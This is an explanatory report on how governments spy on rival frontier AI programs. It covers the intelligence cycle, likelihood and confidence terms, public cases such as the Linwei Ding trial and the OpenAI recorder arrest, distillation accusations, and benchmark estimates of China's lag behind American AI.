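# Spying on rival AI programs: what intelligence can learn, where it fails, and how its estimates have been used

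## What does it mean to spy on a rival's AI program?

Spying on a rival's AI program means secretly gathering information that the people who run it have not published, such as how well their newest models perform or what they plan to do with them. Governments have long spied on one another's weapons and industries in this way. They now want the same kind of information about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because they expect those systems to shift military and economic power. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called on American intelligence agencies to prioritise, collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. A presidential order issued in June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives a similar instruction. It requires the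 Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies, to give priority to foreign AI technologies, their uses and the policies that govern them, where these threaten American interests.

### Kinds of source, and the services that use them

Human intelligence is information that comes from people. Some of it comes from recruited agents, such as one inside a ministry, but overt collectors such as military attachés and debriefers do most of this collection, according to *What is Intelligence?*, an explainer from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). An engineer who tells an official what she heard at a conference abroad has supplied human intelligence.

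Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions; the Belfer Center at Harvard gives the example of a telephone call between foreign adversaries. Cyber espionage means secretly entering a computer system to read or copy information, without damaging anything. The two overlap in practice, but an intrusion can reach documents that were never sent to anyone and so could not be intercepted in transit. ODNI does not list cyber espionage separately among its six basic intelligence sources. Cyber espionage needs its own heading where AI is concerned, because so much of an AI program exists as files.

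Open-source intelligence is the analysis of material anyone may lawfully obtain, such as research papers, job advertisements, procurement notices and commercial satellite images. It isn't spying in the ordinary sense, but it is the baseline for judging secret sources, which are worth their expense and risk only for what they add to the public record. When a company has released its model, outsiders can learn a lot by testing it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published its own evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, as the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) notes. Secret collection has the most to offer on models that developers still keep in-house, because outsiders can't test them.

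Three intelligence services come up repeatedly in this report. *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024) traces the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to the National Security Act of 1947 and the need to coordinate operations abroad and evaluate intelligence for the president. The CIA does most American human intelligence work abroad. The US government created the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1952 to unify its codebreaking and foreign signals intelligence. The NSA also does defensive work, and the June 2026 order gives its AI Security Center a part in helping willing American companies protect their most advanced AI. China's Ministry of State Security, founded in 1983, is the country's main civilian intelligence service. It combines foreign intelligence with counterintelligence (detecting, blocking and misleading foreign spies). The United States largely divides this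 work between the CIA and the FBI.

### What an AI program consists of

A frontier AI program needs compute, the processing power that trains and runs its models. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips (Barnett and Scher 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*), and those chips need buildings and electricity. The program also needs data, and algorithms for turning data and compute into a working model. Companies publish some of these algorithms and guard others closely. Training produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

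Staff are also a target, though the White House's definition of AI technology leaves them out, covering only hardware, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications. Much of what makes a laboratory productive is in its researchers' heads, including their knowledge of which experiments failed. Unreleased models are another target. A developer is usually testing something newer than what it sells, so the public product gives a rival a dated picture. The size of that gap is one of the things the rival would most like to know.

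Most of this is in private companies, in China as well as in the United States. Investors and paying customers have been willing to cover the high cost of chips and salaries, and the leading researchers have gone where the chips are. Usher and colleagues describe a system of innovation in which industry and private institutions have the advantage over governments. The June 2026 order supports their description, since it gives American agencies 120 days to rework their procurement to close the gap between the models the public can use and those available to national security staff. Barnett and Scher call the present arrangement "Light-Touch" and doubt that it will last, because they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance.

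Private ownership makes a rival's AI program easier to spy on in some ways and harder in others. Companies advertise for staff, sell products and court investors, which leaves traces that a secret weapons laboratory would not. But they also exaggerate to attract those same workers, customers and investors. Officials in the rival's government may not know what the country's own companies have built, so even a well-placed source in a ministry could have very little to report.

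### Learning about a program and copying it

Learning about a rival's AI program, which changes what a government believes, is different from copying its technology, which changes what the government or a company it favours can do. A report that a laboratory finished training a large model in May, and that the model did poorly at chemistry, is an example of learning. Stealing training code is mostly copying, and so is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without anyone entering the developer's systems.

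Spying is hard to separate from theft once an intruder is inside a laboratory's network. Suppose a foreign service copies the weights of an unreleased model. If it has enough chips, it can run the model and test it on whatever it likes, which would tell it far more about the model's abilities than any informant could. It has also stolen the laboratory's most valuable property, and the victim has no way of knowing whether the intruder wanted the information or the model itself. An intruder who copied only a table of test results would have learned much of the same information and taken almost nothing that helps to build a model.

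### From a question to an estimate

An official might want to know whether a foreign laboratory has built a model that automates most of its research, because such a laboratory might improve its next models faster than anyone else could. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides the work that follows such a question into planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation.

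During planning, officials and agencies decide what they need to know, and much of the trouble with this question starts there. "Automates most of its research" could mean that the model writes most of the code or, a far stronger claim, that it picks the experiments, runs them and decides what to try next. A laboratory might fit the first description without coming close to the second, and its own staff might disagree about which applies. Collectors need a careful request to know which signs to look for. With a careless one, they look for the wrong thing, and nobody later in the process is likely to notice.

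Suppose four items come in over the next two months. Job advertisements indicate that the laboratory has stopped hiring junior programmers. In an intercepted call, an executive tells an investor that research "more or less runs itself". A former employee tells an interviewer that the model ran experiments overnight and that people threw out much of what it produced. An intrusion yields an internal table of test scores. All of this is raw intelligence, which nobody has yet thoroughly examined. The laboratory might have stopped hiring to save money. The executive has an incentive to impress the investor. The former employee left five months ago, which is a long time in this field. The table may well be genuine, but it shows only how the model did on chosen tasks, not how the laboratory uses it.

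Processing makes this material readable to an analyst through translation, decoding and the writing-up of human-source reports. It can also introduce errors and remove useful information. A translator who does not know the field may turn a remark about automated testing into one about automated research, and an analyst who works from the translation won't notice the error. The service that spoke to the former employee will probably hide his identity to protect him, which also hides some of what the analyst would need to judge him as a source. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive that governs American intelligence analysis, is meant to limit this loss by requiring analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including a source's access, motivation and possible bias.

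Analysis adds the most. Neither the employee's account nor the table settles the question, but together they rule out some answers. The same directive requires analysts to consider other plausible explanations, such as a demonstration staged for the laboratory's investors, and to separate what the sources reported from what the analysts assume. The second rule matters here because an analyst who knows American laboratories may assume that a foreign one divides its work the same way. If the conclusion depends on that assumption, the analyst has to state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

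The result is an intelligence estimate, an agency's formal judgement about something it cannot observe directly. For example, analysts might judge that the laboratory has likely automated most of its routine experiments, but not the choice of what to study. They would separately state that their confidence is low, because the judgement rests mainly on one former employee and one undated document.

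### Likelihood and confidence

"Likely" has a fixed meaning in that estimate. ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203 gives analysts two sets of terms, ties both to the same ranges of probability, and strongly discourages mixing the two sets.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
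| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

An official who reads "likely" should therefore allow a chance of between 20 and 45 percent that the judgement is wrong.

Confidence reflects how much evidence analysts have, how good it is, how sound their reasoning is and how well they understand the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50 percent with high confidence. Someone who has just picked up a stranger's coin may also say 50 percent, but with much less evidence, and ten tosses could change that person's mind. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse the two.

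They confuse likelihood with confidence anyway, and so do some of the agencies. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, reviewed the practice in a 2019 paper that the government released in 2024. The paper found that agencies disagreed about what should determine confidence. All of them put the quality of the sources first, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. The two measures are also not fully independent. In the paper's example, which uses two made-up countries, an analyst can sensibly hold with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But it makes no sense to call the invasion almost certain and then profess low confidence, because thin evidence should already have pulled the likelihood back from the extremes. Analysts also may not keep closely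 to the scale. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, who reports having written and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that only a tiny share used the directive's framework. That is only one practitioner's recollection, but it is a reason to be careful about reading an exact range into every "likely" in a published assessment.

### The decision, and what the rival intends

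Dissemination delivers the estimate to the official, often in shortened form, and a qualifier is easily lost or misread along the way. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a case from 1951, when he sat on the board that drew up American estimates. The board had called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc "a serious possibility", and a senior State Department reader asked what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the reader, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the phrase, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Fixed scales were meant to prevent such misunderstandings, but the scales have changed over time. Kent's chart put "probable" at 75 percent, give or take about 12, while today's range for the same word starts at 55.

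The official still has to decide whether, for example, to tighten controls on chip exports, press domestic laboratories to move faster or propose talks. The estimate cannot settle that. A 30 percent chance may be enough for an official who fears being overtaken, but one who fears setting off a race may want to be nearly sure. The estimate may also be out of date, because the laboratory may have moved to a newer model during the two months of collection and some weeks of drafting. When the official asks further questions, the cycle starts again.

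One of those questions will probably be what the rival means to do with the model. Intelligence officers separate capabilities, what a rival can do, from intentions, what it plans or wants to do, and evidence about one can be a poor guide to the other. Kent explained why with a briefing about an airfield. The runway's existence is a fact, visible in a photograph. The claim that the airfield is military is a judgement about something knowable that the analyst doesn't know for certain. It may be impossible for anyone to know whether the other side will lengthen the runway, because the other side may not have decided.

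The same ladder applies to an AI laboratory. A satellite image can establish that a data centre stands on a given site. It is harder to find out what an unreleased model can do, but people inside the laboratory have tested it, and in principle a source could report the results. The government may not yet have decided whether to give that model to its armed forces next year, in which case even the best-placed agent could report only who is arguing for what.

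## What is publicly known about such spying today?

Governments rarely describe their own espionage, so most of what the public knows about it comes from people who are accusing someone else. These statements differ in weight. A conviction comes only after the defence has had a chance to challenge the evidence. A criminal charge has to meet a much lower standard and shows only what prosecutors believe they can prove. Named officials have to answer for what they say, while readers can't check the access or motives of anonymous officials. A government that accuses a rival without publishing evidence may be right, but outsiders have little reason to believe it beyond their trust in that government. An official who admits that his own side spies is probably telling the truth about that, though he may exaggerate how well it spies.

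### American spying on Chinese companies

The plainest admission came from Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, at a cybersecurity conference in Washington on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he said that competition with China calls for different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information is in the private sector, outside traditional government and military systems. Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american. Anunțul adjunctului CIA*, a Romanian summary of the New York Times report on the speech, gives more of the argument. Western officials maintain that China has no business community independent of the Communist Party, and Ellis concluded that Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology are therefore a legitimate target. "Legitimate target" is a paraphrase and may not be his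 exact wording. In a short interview afterwards, he added that the United States had always collected information in one way or another, but that it was no longer only about tanks, missiles and submarines.

Ellis was speaking officially and on the record about his own agency, so his statement is good evidence that the CIA is trying to spy on Chinese AI companies, but not that it has succeeded. He named no company and described no operation. He also had reasons to talk up the work. Global Times' *From military targets to businesses, CIA is aiming to leave almost nothing*, a commentary in Chinese state media, argues that he was really addressing American policymakers, who decide whether a Cold War agency still deserves its funding. Global Times has its own reasons to say this, but Ellis did also talk about recruitment in the same appearance, saying that the CIA was taking in its largest class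 of operations officers in 20 years.

It is less clear why the CIA wants the information. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025), Ellis said the top priority was China, and in particular helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in AI, chips, biotechnology and batteries. That sounds more like commercial help than warning a president about a foreign weapon. Earlier administrations had tried to keep the two separate, most formally in a 2015 understanding with Beijing.

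The CIA had turned its attention to Chinese technology firms well before Ellis took office. The New York Times reported the shift in December 2023, in an article that The Boston Globe also ran, as *Chinese spy agency rising to challenge the CIA*. The reporters interviewed more than two dozen current and former American officials, most of them anonymous. The CIA's spending on China had doubled since the start of the Biden administration, and the agency was putting resources into collecting data on Chinese companies that worked on AI and quantum computing. It had also set up separate centres for China and technology. David Cohen, then its deputy director, said on the record that the agency had been counting tanks and studying missiles for longer than it had been "sharply focused on the capability of semiconductors or AI algorithms".

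According to the same article, some policymakers said privately that the effort was falling short and that Chinese companies and the Chinese military kept surprising the American government with their advances. This is a rare hint about results, but the remarks are anonymous, three years old, and from people who may have wanted a bigger effort. Still, they fit Cohen's admission that the agency had come to the subject late.

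The official record also includes the White House instructions in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the order of June 2026, but these do not show how much intelligence on foreign frontier AI the agencies have obtained. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, at the head of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton thus has a second post concerned with AI, which is relevant when he comments on a case.

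China's Ministry of Commerce responded to Ellis within three days. In a statement published by the state news agency Xinhua as *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), a ministry spokesperson demanded that the United States stop spying on Chinese enterprises, accused it of double standards and threatened severe punishment under laws such as China's Counter-Espionage Law. The spokesperson objected to the policy but identified no American operation against a Chinese AI company. According to Global Times, China's Ministry of State Security has separately claimed that the CIA's networks in China have suffered a "fatal blow" in recent years. Outsiders can't check that claim, and the ministry would want potential informants to believe it whether or not it was true.

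### Two cases that reached court

On the Chinese side, courts have most closely examined the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. A San Francisco jury convicted him on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California's announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its other processors, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During the same period he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and then began to found one of his own.

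On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out half of the verdict, all seven counts of economic espionage (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Those counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found the evidence insufficient. His order, as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, limits the question to what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was copying the files. The prosecutors' most striking exhibit was Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China to reach the international level in computing infrastructure. He wrote it in late 2023, months after the copying, which may be why it was not enough to sustain the charges.

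Ding's trade-secret convictions stand while he appeals. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for a systematic theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has also imposed sanctions on his business network, but these are an executive decision and do not add to the court's findings.

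A court has found that Ding, an engineer, stole plans of Google's AI infrastructure for his own ventures, but that the evidence was too weak to tie the theft to the Chinese state. Prosecutors mentioned no intelligence service in their announcement. The case is also closer to copying a rival's work than to learning about the rival. A document Ding circulated to promote his company said it only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and then adapt it to China. A Chinese analyst could have learned a lot from the stolen plans about how Google trains its models, but the trial produced no finding that one saw them.

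Prosecutors can sometimes prove a link to China's Ministry of State Security, though the two cases described here did not concern AI. The Boston Globe article describes a Chinese officer whom the FBI arrested in Brussels in 2018 over aerospace secrets. The officer was the first from that ministry to be extradited to the United States. The Indian business daily Mint reports that two men more recently pleaded guilty in a case in which prosecutors said the ministry had tried to recruit people in the US Navy.

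The second AI case is still pending. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where staff often discussed research and product plans. Nine days later the FBI arrested an engineer, a Saudi national who had joined the company in July 2025. In the criminal complaint, described in CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, prosecutors allege that he used an office tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met, and that an account associated with his wife had asked a chatbot about building and hiding such a recorder. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He has pleaded not guilty to a charge of intercepting oral communications, which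 carries up to five years in prison.

Senior officials quickly described the arrest as a matter of national security. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, quotes the attorney general, Todd Blanche, describing an attempt "by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications". Clayton implied much the same. The complaint did not explain why the engineer wanted the recordings. In a later filing, prosecutors alleged that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. They left open whether he meant to enrich himself, to help a foreign government, or both.

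By late November the suggestion of state espionage had largely dropped out of the case, and no state is currently accused in court of being behind the device. Prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Judge Alex Tse, who granted bail on 24 November, said that "there is no spy story" before him at present. Prosecutors still say that investigators found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that he had trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove illusory. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

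### What officials say without giving their names

The most detailed account of a Chinese intelligence effort directed at AI comes from unnamed officials. Buckley and Barnes, two New York Times reporters, wrote in November 2026 that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had created a working team on advanced chips that reports directly to him. They cite current and former security and intelligence officials from the United States, Europe and Asian countries other than China. According to these officials, the team has worked for at least two years to get around American export controls. It helps Chinese companies buy and smuggle chips, and collects intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains.

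Sources in several countries are better evidence than a source in one, but allied services share reports, so several officials may be repeating a single original. Chen's own writing supports part of the account. In an April article in a Communist Party journal, he called for a deeper "struggle against blockades" and for progress on technologies that China cannot get by "asking, buying or pleading". Alex Joske, a consultant who studies the Chinese security services, reads this as a signal to officers that competition over AI is now a long-term priority. The article confirms the priority, but the claims about the team and the smuggling still depend on the anonymous officials.

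The officials mostly describe procurement. Knowing which supplier has spare chips and which shipping route customs officers neglect helps China build its own models, but Chen could not use it to judge how good the next American model will be. In September he cited Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cybersecurity threats, but he could have learned about both from the technology press.

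The accusation about Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips in question, is weaker. Unnamed US officials suspect that a businesswoman close to Nvidia's then chief executive was working with Chinese intelligence, and they allege that she passed information about him to Beijing. He lost his post in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with her. According to Mint, Nvidia's board says it has no reason to believe the affair compromised national security and has opened an internal investigation. President Trump says the FBI is looking into the matter. China has dismissed the claims as "pure fabrication", and the woman has not responded to requests for comment. Buckley and Barnes acknowledge that it is unclear what role, if any, she has in the ministry's chip effort.

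Officials in Singapore, like some Americans, suspect that Chinese intelligence recruited her. But Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at the British foreign intelligence service MI6, says that nobody has offered solid evidence either way. The American government is also investigating a Singapore company connected with her over alleged chip smuggling. The company denies the allegation, and proving it would not show that she was a spy.

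Inkster does think Chinese intelligence would have seen the chief executive as a target, because he was close to Trump and could influence the American position on chip exports. A source near him could learn which way Washington was leaning before it announced a rule. Gathering this intelligence about American intentions would not require access to chip designs, which makes the allegation plausible but adds no evidence for it.

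In September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, asserted that a Chinese research institute was funding British academic work on AI and passing it to the Ministry of State Security. It thought that more than 100 academics might have helped without knowing whom they were helping. Joske similarly describes the ministry using people as sources without telling them whom they work for. If he and MI5 are right, many of those who supply China with information about Western AI would honestly deny it, and investigators would struggle to charge them.

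### Accusations of distillation and hacking

On the day that Ellis spoke, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory accusing several leading Chinese AI companies of distillation on an industrial scale. In April the White House had already accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract information from American models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says that three Chinese firms sent its models more than 16 million prompts to train their own.

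Anthropic can count prompts in its own records, so the figure probably has some basis. Identifying the firm behind a proxy account requires more inference, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses. A firm doesn't need an intelligence service to send prompts to a product on sale, but anyone who sends a model millions of questions will also learn a lot about what it can do.

The advisory contains something close to a published intelligence judgement on Chinese laboratories. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *因應中國雙重威脅 CIA：AI半導體中企成情報目標*, quotes the agencies as concluding that distillation, which they say these firms have practised since at least 2024, is at the core of how they develop their models. The agencies infer this from the scale and technical sophistication of the activity, which American companies can see only from their own end. It would take evidence from inside a Chinese laboratory,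 such as a record of its training data, to establish how much of a model's ability came from distillation and how much from the laboratory's own research. The Commerce Ministry spokesperson who answered Ellis insisted that China's breakthroughs in AI came from its own researchers and enterprises.

The hacking accusations of December 2026 are a different matter, because AI was the suspected tool and the victims were government agencies. The New York Times reported on 4 December that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of using Artex, a program that automates attacks, to break into systems used by the CIA and the FBI. A Chinese embassy spokesperson replied that China opposes hacking and the use of cybersecurity issues "to smear China", according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

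Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* gives several reasons for caution. The CIA system was unclassified, and an American official told the Associated Press that the intruders had reached no classified information. Investigators had not established whether the intruders took anything particularly sensitive. The FBI had warned about Artex on 13 November without mentioning these breaches or attributing them to China. By then, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, so many people could have used the program. Microsoft has linked it to a China-aligned group that attacked hundreds of organisations, but that does not show the same group was responsible here.

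The breach bears on rival AI programs because CIA staff used the system to analyse open-source intelligence, and an intruder who could see their searches might learn which foreign companies and laboratories interested them. Nobody has reported that this happened. When Fox News asked Trump about Chinese espionage, he played it down. "We spy on China, they spy on us," he said, adding that he thought the Americans were better at it.

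### Operations that stay secret

Each of these stories became public because an operation failed, an official chose to talk or a company complained. A successful operation stays secret, at least for many years. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how much spying goes on or who does more of it. Suppose two services each run twenty operations against foreign AI laboratories, and five of the first service's operations are exposed but only one of the second's. Newspaper readers would think the first service was five times as active, although the real difference was that it was clumsier or faced better defenders.

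The two countries also differ in what they make public. American prosecutors file complaints that anyone can read and try their cases in open court, and reporters in Washington can find officials who will talk. Chinese accusations of American spying have so far been general. No American operation against a particular Chinese AI company appears in the accounts above, although Ellis has said that such companies are targets. Either the operations have stayed secret or they have achieved very little, and the public record doesn't show which.

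American defenders may also be missing much of the spying. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that counterintelligence had not kept up with the threat to AI companies (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, blamed this on the years after the September 2001 attacks, when counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Witnesses who want more money for a problem tend to describe it as large, and these witnesses gave no count of successful thefts. But if few people are watching the laboratories, the list of known cases would be short whether or not spying was common.

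Mint cites two figures for the size of the Chinese services, but neither includes a count of the people who target foreign AI. An unnamed European intelligence agency estimated that about 600,000 people work for the Chinese state on intelligence and security, and the FBI assessed in 2023 that hackers backed by China outnumber its own cyber staff by at least 50 to 1.

A government would learn most about a rival's program by reading the test results of an unreleased model or listening to executives decide what to do with it. Apart from the OpenAI recordings, which prosecutors have not tied to any state, no public case from either country involves this kind of spying. It would also be among the hardest kinds to notice, because the victim would still have everything it had before. Even a theft of files can take a long time to become public. Ding began copying in May 2022, and prosecutors first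 charged him in March 2024. Even if someone caught an intrusion that began in late 2026, at that pace the public would not hear of it until the second half of 2028.

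## What could hacking and human sources reveal about a rival's AI capabilities?

Tests of released Chinese models already show roughly how far China trails the United States in AI. Most estimates of the gap published in 2026 were between three and nine months. Hacking and human sources could reveal what these tests miss.

### What the public record shows

Mahmood (2026) testified to a House committee in April that Chinese frontier AI was about seven months behind America's (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). He took the figure from the research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one index. But seven months is Epoch's average for the period since 2023, during which the gap ranged from four to 14 months, rather than a measurement of the gap in April 2026.

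Analysts typically measure a Chinese model's lag by finding the American model that performed about as well and counting the months between the two releases. The result depends heavily on the tests used. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its V4 Pro model in April 2026, and the company's own published results put it about two months behind. The American testing centre CAISI (2026) found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model only on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 Pro matched a model five months older on short tasks, but did worse than one seven months older in a long simulated attack on a company network.

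CAISI's method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which put all the models on one scale. V4 Pro came out 460 points below GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. This gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times V4 Pro's.

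V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, it scored 90 percent against GPT-5.5's 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44 percent against 78. Developers choose which results to publish, and public test questions can end up in training data, so the private test is probably the better guide. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls, so it has an interest in the results. But it committed to its tests in advance, which limited its ability to pick the results it wanted.

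Other estimates compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three months. On hacking, AISI put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025. These figures only roughly measure China's position, though readers often use them that way because Chinese companies make the leading open models. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

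The much-repeated 3% figure is a difference in scores on a single benchmark rather than a lag. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence compared the two scores in October 2026, 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for one of Anthropic's. When the leading models all score highly on a test, models with similar scores can still differ greatly in what they can do elsewhere.

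Public impressions of a model can change quickly, as they did with Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. When it came out on 16 July 2026, it beat the leading American models in one test of front-end coding, which prompted the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of its hacking ability. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The testers had used only a small set of tests and called the results preliminary. Kimi K3 also fell from third in the world on a general ranking in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

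In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecast that China's lag could grow to nine months, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American developers had improved their defences against distillation. For models already released, the article cited an Epoch figure of six to seven months. Together, the estimates support a lag of less than a year for released models, but anyone who quotes a single number should say which models and tests it came from.

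### Mapping Chinese research from open sources

Benchmarks can't show what a country's researchers are working towards. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to find out from public material, much of it in Chinese. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it appeared in July 2022, before ChatGPT.

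They avoided the term AGI because it ties the goal too closely to human intelligence, and searched instead for work on "general AI", meaning software that can cope with new situations on its own. They then sorted Chinese work into three areas: mainstream machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers. They selected institutions based on professional standing, achievements, publications and stated aims, and described about 30 of them. They also built a prototype "watchboard", a database meant to warn analysts of new developments.

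Hannas and colleagues found that large companies had openly declared an interest in general AI. Baidu announced in 2017 that it meant to build a research platform for it, and Alibaba's research academy said in 2021 that it wanted to create the world's leading AGI model. The researchers needed no secret source to report these aims, but they could not say how close anyone was to achieving them. They also admitted that they might have missed an important advance in a provincial laboratory.

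A list from 2022 could not have included DeepSeek or Moonshot, because neither company existed yet. Within about three years, both were among the most closely watched Chinese developers. Analysts who keep a watchboard therefore need a way to notice new companies as well as files on the old ones.

### What open sources leave out

China's models have kept lagging in these evaluations. CAISI (2025) had earlier judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be China's best model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. Yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up or about to win. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, attributes this partly to a suspicion that benchmarks miss something, such as a secret advantage that will soon speed China up. She thinks this anxiety leads people to overreact to selective evidence. She may well be right, but tests of released models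 can't rule out a secret advantage that lies outside those models.

The table lists seven things outsiders usually can't see and what each kind of source might contribute. Copied records include anything obtained by interception or cyber espionage.

| Hidden matter | Open sources | Intercepted or copied records | Human source | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of unreleased models | Pace of past releases; hints from executives | Internal test scores; the weights themselves | Which jobs staff trust the model to do | Taking the best score for normal performance |
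| Failed training runs | Late or cancelled releases | Training logs; changes of schedule | Why the run failed and what comes next | Treating a routine restart as a crisis |
| Algorithmic methods | Papers; released models; prices | Training code; notes on experiments | Which methods mattered and which were dead ends | Assuming that a published method is the one in use |
| Real chip holdings | Procurement notices; satellite images; company accounts | Inventories; rental contracts; usage records | How many chips are idle or broken | Counting chips delivered as chips at work |
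| Security | Job advertisements; reported breaches | Audits; access rules | Whether staff follow the rules | Taking a written rule for actual practice |
| Safety problems | Published safety tests; outside evaluations | Incident reports; unpublished evaluations | Whether managers delay releases over them | Blaming the laboratory that looks hardest for problems |
| Degree of automated research | Hiring; company claims | Records of who or what ran each experiment | Who decides what to study next | Equating code written with research done |

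A good source of one kind often clarifies a weak source of another. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has allegedly postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. An outsider who saw only the delay might have guessed that a training run had failed. A schedule copied by hackers might show which model was delayed and by how long. An engineer at the company could explain why, though the engineer might know only the reason management gave staff.

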